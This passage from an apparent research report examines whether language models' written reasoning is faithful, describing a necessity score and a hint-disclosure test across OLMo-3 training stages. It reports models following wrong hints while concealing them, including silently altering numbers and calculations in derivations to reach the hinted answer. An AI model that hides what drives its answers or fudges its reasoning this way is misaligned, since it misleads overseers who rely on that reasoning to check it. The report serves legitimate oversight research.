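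The score is 0 when the reasoning makes no difference and close to 1 when the answer is very unlikely without it. As training went on, the models that had the answer in their prompts scored lower than the comparison models on all three puzzles, so the measure detected them.

But the test was easier than it would be in practice, because Liu and colleagues left the correct answer in the prompt when they measured p₀, so the model only had to copy it. A student trained on answer-conditioned data would have no answer to copy, so the measure would have to detect a guess the student formed by itself.

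The score is also hard to interpret on easy questions. If p₁ is 0.99 and p₀ is 0.90, the model almost always gives the same answer without reasoning, yet the necessity score is 0.83. If p₀ drops to 0.05, the score rises only to 0.99. Liu and colleagues compare each model with its state before training instead of relying on the absolute score, and an auditor should do the same.

Liu and colleagues used puzzles that a similar-sized model solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. The model normally needs its written steps on such tasks, so those steps are more likely to reflect how it reached the answer. They cite earlier work suggesting that written reasoning may be reliable only on tasks like these. If so, overseers should trust it least when the model could have answered without it.

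### Whether models mention the hints they use

A more direct test is to put a hint in the prompt and see whether the model acknowledges using it. The hint usually points to a wrong answer, because a model that gives the right answer may have worked it out without the hint.

Dhoot ran this test on four public versions of OLMo-3, each from a different stage of training. The hint was a wrong answer in a data tag above the question. Dhoot chose 100 exam questions that the model could often answer without a hint and ran each one 20 times at each stage. Another model then judged whether the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence.

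The pretrained model followed the hint in about 10% of attempts. It rarely disclosed this, mostly because its text was repetitive, empty or badly ordered. After fine-tuning on example responses, the model followed hints nearly twice as often but concealed their influence in only 43% of those cases. It often worked out the correct answer, noted that the tag gave a different one, and then chose the tag's answer.

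After DPO, the model followed hints slightly less often, but concealment rose above 50%. In 42% of the transcripts that Dhoot describes from this stage, the model silently changed numbers, dropped minus signs or altered calculations to reach the hinted answer. This is close to the "correct-then-fudge" pattern in Ikram and colleagues' data, except that the model hid the change inside the derivation. After the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model followed hints even less often but was about as likely to conceal the ones it followed.

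Dhoot's experiment doesn't establish that DPO itself is to blame, because the training data changed along with the method and the experiment covered only one family of models. It also doesn't show whether the training responses were written using gold answers. To measure the effect of gold answers, a builder could run the same test on student models trained on two versions of one dataset, one written with access to the gold answers and one without.

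Correct hints would need a separate test, because they may give the model nothing to report. A wrong hint gives the model a contradiction to mention, and the fine-tuned model mentioned it in half of its transcripts.
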